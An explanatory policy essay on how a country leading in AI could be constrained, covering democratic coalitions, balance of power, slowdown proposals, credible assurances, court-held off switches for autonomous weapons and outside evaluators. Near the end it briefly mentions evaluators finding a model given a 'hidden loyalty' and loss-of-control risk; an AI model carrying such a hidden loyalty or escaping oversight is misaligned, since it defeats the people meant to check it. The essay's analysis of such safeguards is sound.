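Weaker states would have little power over a country far ahead in AI, so the limits on that country would depend mostly on how it gained its lead and what it had agreed to beforehand. Writers on AI policy have suggested four broad strategies: democracies could hold the lead, rivals could keep one another roughly level, governments could build the most powerful AI together, or everyone could slow down. Threats to sabotage AI projects might help enforce a balance or a slowdown.

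### A lead held by democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made perhaps the best-known case for a democratic lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on making drones. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He argues that if AI also lets autocrats repress their people permanently, it matters even more that the most powerful countries are democracies.

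He proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Members would remain sovereign, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Other countries could join once they met these standards.

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Joe Biden on AI, made a similar case to the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein in 2025. He said American leadership in AI was fundamental to national security. He also quoted President John F. Kennedy's argument that only a pre-eminent United States could help decide whether space became a place of peace or war.

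Critics doubt that a democracy with so much power would stay constrained. Venezuela's leaders dismantled its democracy without AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of strength irrelevant.

Amodei accepts much of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his view that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also doubts that anyone can safely entrust the most capable AI entirely to either governments or companies. Buchanan's side could cite the Biden administration's 2024 rules barring security agencies from using AI to track people merely for exercising their constitutional rights. But those rules were presidential policy, so a later president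 can withdraw them without asking Congress.

Allies might enforce the coalition's standards, but probably not against its strongest member. NATO's 1949 founding treaty refers to democracy and the rule of law, yet one founding member, Portugal, was a dictatorship, and Greece stayed in the alliance after its army seized power in 1967. A democratic AI coalition would need American chips and models far more than NATO needed Portugal. Amodei's strategy therefore relies mainly on safeguards inside the leading country, which would have to adopt them before its lead was secure.

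### A balance between rivals

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he wants democracies to keep enough strength to deter aggression and defend themselves, rather than seek an overwhelming advantage. Under that balance of power, every government could still lose a war and would still have to compete.

Governments have negotiated a balance of power before. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, and the limits held until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. AI capabilities cannot be counted as easily as battleships. Patell and Guest describe a possible substitute, in which locks built into AI chips would stop a country from using the chips for purposes that countries had agreed to prohibit. Two of the main developers of this idea have discussed using the locks to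 preserve a balance even if one country would otherwise pull far ahead. The technology may take several years to develop.

A balance of power between two countries would keep each under pressure from its rival, as in the past, but that pressure might now push governments to automate instead of bargaining with their citizens. The balance would do more to prevent one government from dominating the world than to protect people in either country from their own government.

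### A shared international project

In a shared project, no single government would control the most powerful AI. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the plan failed. A country ahead in AI would face the same timing problem, because it would have to give up its lead before it knew whether the others would keep the agreement.

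The effect on domestic government would depend on which uses of the shared AI each member could veto. If every member had to approve each major use, a president could not turn the AI against his opponents without foreign consent, but other governments might give it. The monarchs of the Holy Alliance helped one another suppress revolts, and governments that jointly owned the world's best surveillance system might do the same. If the project included every major power, citizens would also have no freer rival state to flee to, just as they would have none under a world government.

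### A coordinated slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, but he insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies.

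Those aims are hard to reconcile if China doesn't slow down too. Suppose China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace, while American companies halve theirs. China then draws level after 14 months. American companies will have spent those 14 months on progress that would otherwise have taken seven, so they gain only seven months. A milder or harsher slowdown changes when China catches up, but the time gained always equals the original lead. The United States could gain a year or two only if China also slowed down or the American lead were much larger. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports and distillation, which might slow China if its developers depend heavily on American models.

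Neither government has welcomed the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected it and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". Later that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel might help stop an accident from turning into a war, but neither measure limits what the two governments build or how they treat their citizens. A few days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

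In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies police themselves and notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. That November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Replying in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the best practices Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

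A government that enforced a slowdown would need the power to inspect and block AI models, and a president could use that power to control the companies. In his June essay, Amodei tried to limit this danger by proposing that the government could block a model only because of risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made those risks worse. He also wants protections against political favouritism.

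### Would rivals believe an American promise?

A country that was pulling ahead could try to reassure its rivals by promising restraint. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. Their concern is "trampling", or using AI to threaten another country's survival. A rival that expected to be trampled might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. American companies' independence from their government might not reassure such a rival. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

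Patell and Guest use game theory to ask which promises an aggressive government could fake. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 in a preventive war. A restrained government would sacrifice at most 30 to make a gesture that prevented the war, while an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 130 because it would also get the chance to dominate. A large sacrifice therefore doesn't prove good intentions. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows what an aggressive government would gain or lose once it was strong enough to dominate.

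| Assurance | If it keeps its promise | If it breaks its promise | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gesture that has already cost 40 | −40 | 60 | Breaks it |
| A public promise, with a loss of reputation worth 40 for breaking it | 0 | 60 | Breaks it |
| Assets worth 120 in foreign hands, which it loses if it breaks the promise | 0 | −20 | Keeps it |
| The same assets, after economic growth has made them worth only 20 to it | 0 | 80 | Breaks it |

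A promise restrains an aggressive government only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be a large enough loss. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might no longer need anyone's goodwill.

They think assets held abroad are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. That country could then destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But an American government with overwhelming power might be able to take the chips back by force. The United States might also have grown so rich that it no longer cared about losing them, as in the last row of the table.

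An assurance would reliably survive a shift in power only if the leading state could not choose to break it. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and automatic triggers that would disable American weapons or data centres if the United States struck first. Both ideas are speculative. Rivals would have to verify that the United States had no other powerful weapons, and an AI that refused to attack anyone might still help to invent weapons for an attack.

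The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a milder automatic penalty. If one of the parties complained that Iran had broken the agreement, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that even an automatic penalty can depend on governments to carry it out.

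Weaker assurances may be enough while rivals are unsure whether AI will give the United States dominance. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 30 in a preventive war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30 per cent. It sees a 70 per cent chance that AI can make a country dominant, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then achieve dominance, and a 70 per cent chance that it would use that dominance to trample others. Multiplied together, these give about a 34 per cent chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If American assurances lower only the last figure to 60 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 29 per cent and the rival waits.

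Most of these assurances would not protect Americans from their own government. They promise respect for other countries' sovereignty, and a government could keep that promise while repressing its own people. The main exceptions are the proposals to strengthen Congress, such as requiring presidents to consult it before using force. Patell and Guest warn that old definitions could leave gaps in such rules. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces lasting more than a week", but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within a day.

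### Laws on what a government may do

Amodei wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for analysis. Courts could enforce such laws if the president respected their rulings. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and he gave the mills back.

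If a US president defied a court ruling, judges would have no troops of their own to enforce it. The Supreme Court decided in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. Congress can impeach and remove a president, but removal requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted one. Enforcement might depend on whether officials and soldiers obeyed the court or the president.

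Courts would need another way to enforce their rulings if machines replaced the officials and soldiers who now carry them out. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to court orders and legislation. This might work better than relying on a frightened officer's conscience, but only if the executive could not secretly remove the switch, so someone outside the executive would have to keep checking that it was still in place.

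### Suppliers that can refuse

In 2026 the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department tested whether a company could limit how a government used its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, and issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March.

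The courts have disagreed. That summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the legal question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

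The judges in the Anthropic case accepted that the Pentagon could treat restrictions built into a model as a security risk. An AI trained to refuse to help with a coup would have such restrictions too, so a defence department might be able to exclude it on the same grounds.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and said the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before finding reasons for it. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case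 Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic did not give way, and the appeals court's ruling lets other parts of the government keep using Claude. But the company lost its defence work, and it could not stop the Pentagon from buying a competitor's model.

Having several AI suppliers protects a country against a company that tries to seize power, but also makes it easier for a president to find one that will do what he wants. If each company had an 80 per cent chance of refusing an abusive request, and they decided independently, he would have a 20 per cent chance of getting his way with a single supplier and a 67 per cent chance with five. A law requiring every company to refuse such requests could solve this. The president's officials could not be trusted to enforce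 it against him, so private citizens or Congress would need the right to take violations to court.

### AI for legislatures and courts

Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Judges could enforce this by dismissing cases in which the government had an unfair advantage. Legislatures and courts could have similar access for their own work. Congress has built up its own expertise before. It created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over spending, so that it would not have to rely on his figures. But it can also give up expertise, as it did in 1995 when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment.

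Congress might not be independent enough if it rented AI from a company, because the company could switch the AI off, as Anthropic did with its best models in June 2026. Congress would be safer with its own copies on its own computers. It would also need the executive's records, but in some circumstances presidents can tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert operation.

The Congress that Americans elected on 3 November 2026 meets on 3 January 2027. By October, voters were pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A majority in either house can demand documents, question officials under oath and refuse to approve spending. New legal limits are much harder to impose, because a president can veto them. In 2019 both houses voted to end American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed the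 measure and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and external audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its terms concern what companies do with AI and include little about what a president may do with it.

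On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology programmes. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI. The group might restrain a reckless company, but it reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it lacks the independence to restrain the president.

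The evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies would be more independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. They might discover that someone had given a model a hidden loyalty, or that a company was helping officials break the law. But they could not see what the government did with its own copy of a model on a secret network, and they would need to report to someone with the power to act.

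Auditors inside the government can see more, but are easier to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies. Months later a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, serves a fifteen-year term, and a president acting alone cannot end it early. An office with similar protection could inspect the government's AI systems and report any attempt to remove their safeguards.

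Oversight would still require access to the most secret programmes. The Defense Department can restrict information about some of them to a handful of members of Congress and their staff, and Patell and Guest suggest ending that power for weapons developed with AI. Congress could pass a bill to make this change, but a president who wanted to keep such weapons hidden could veto it.
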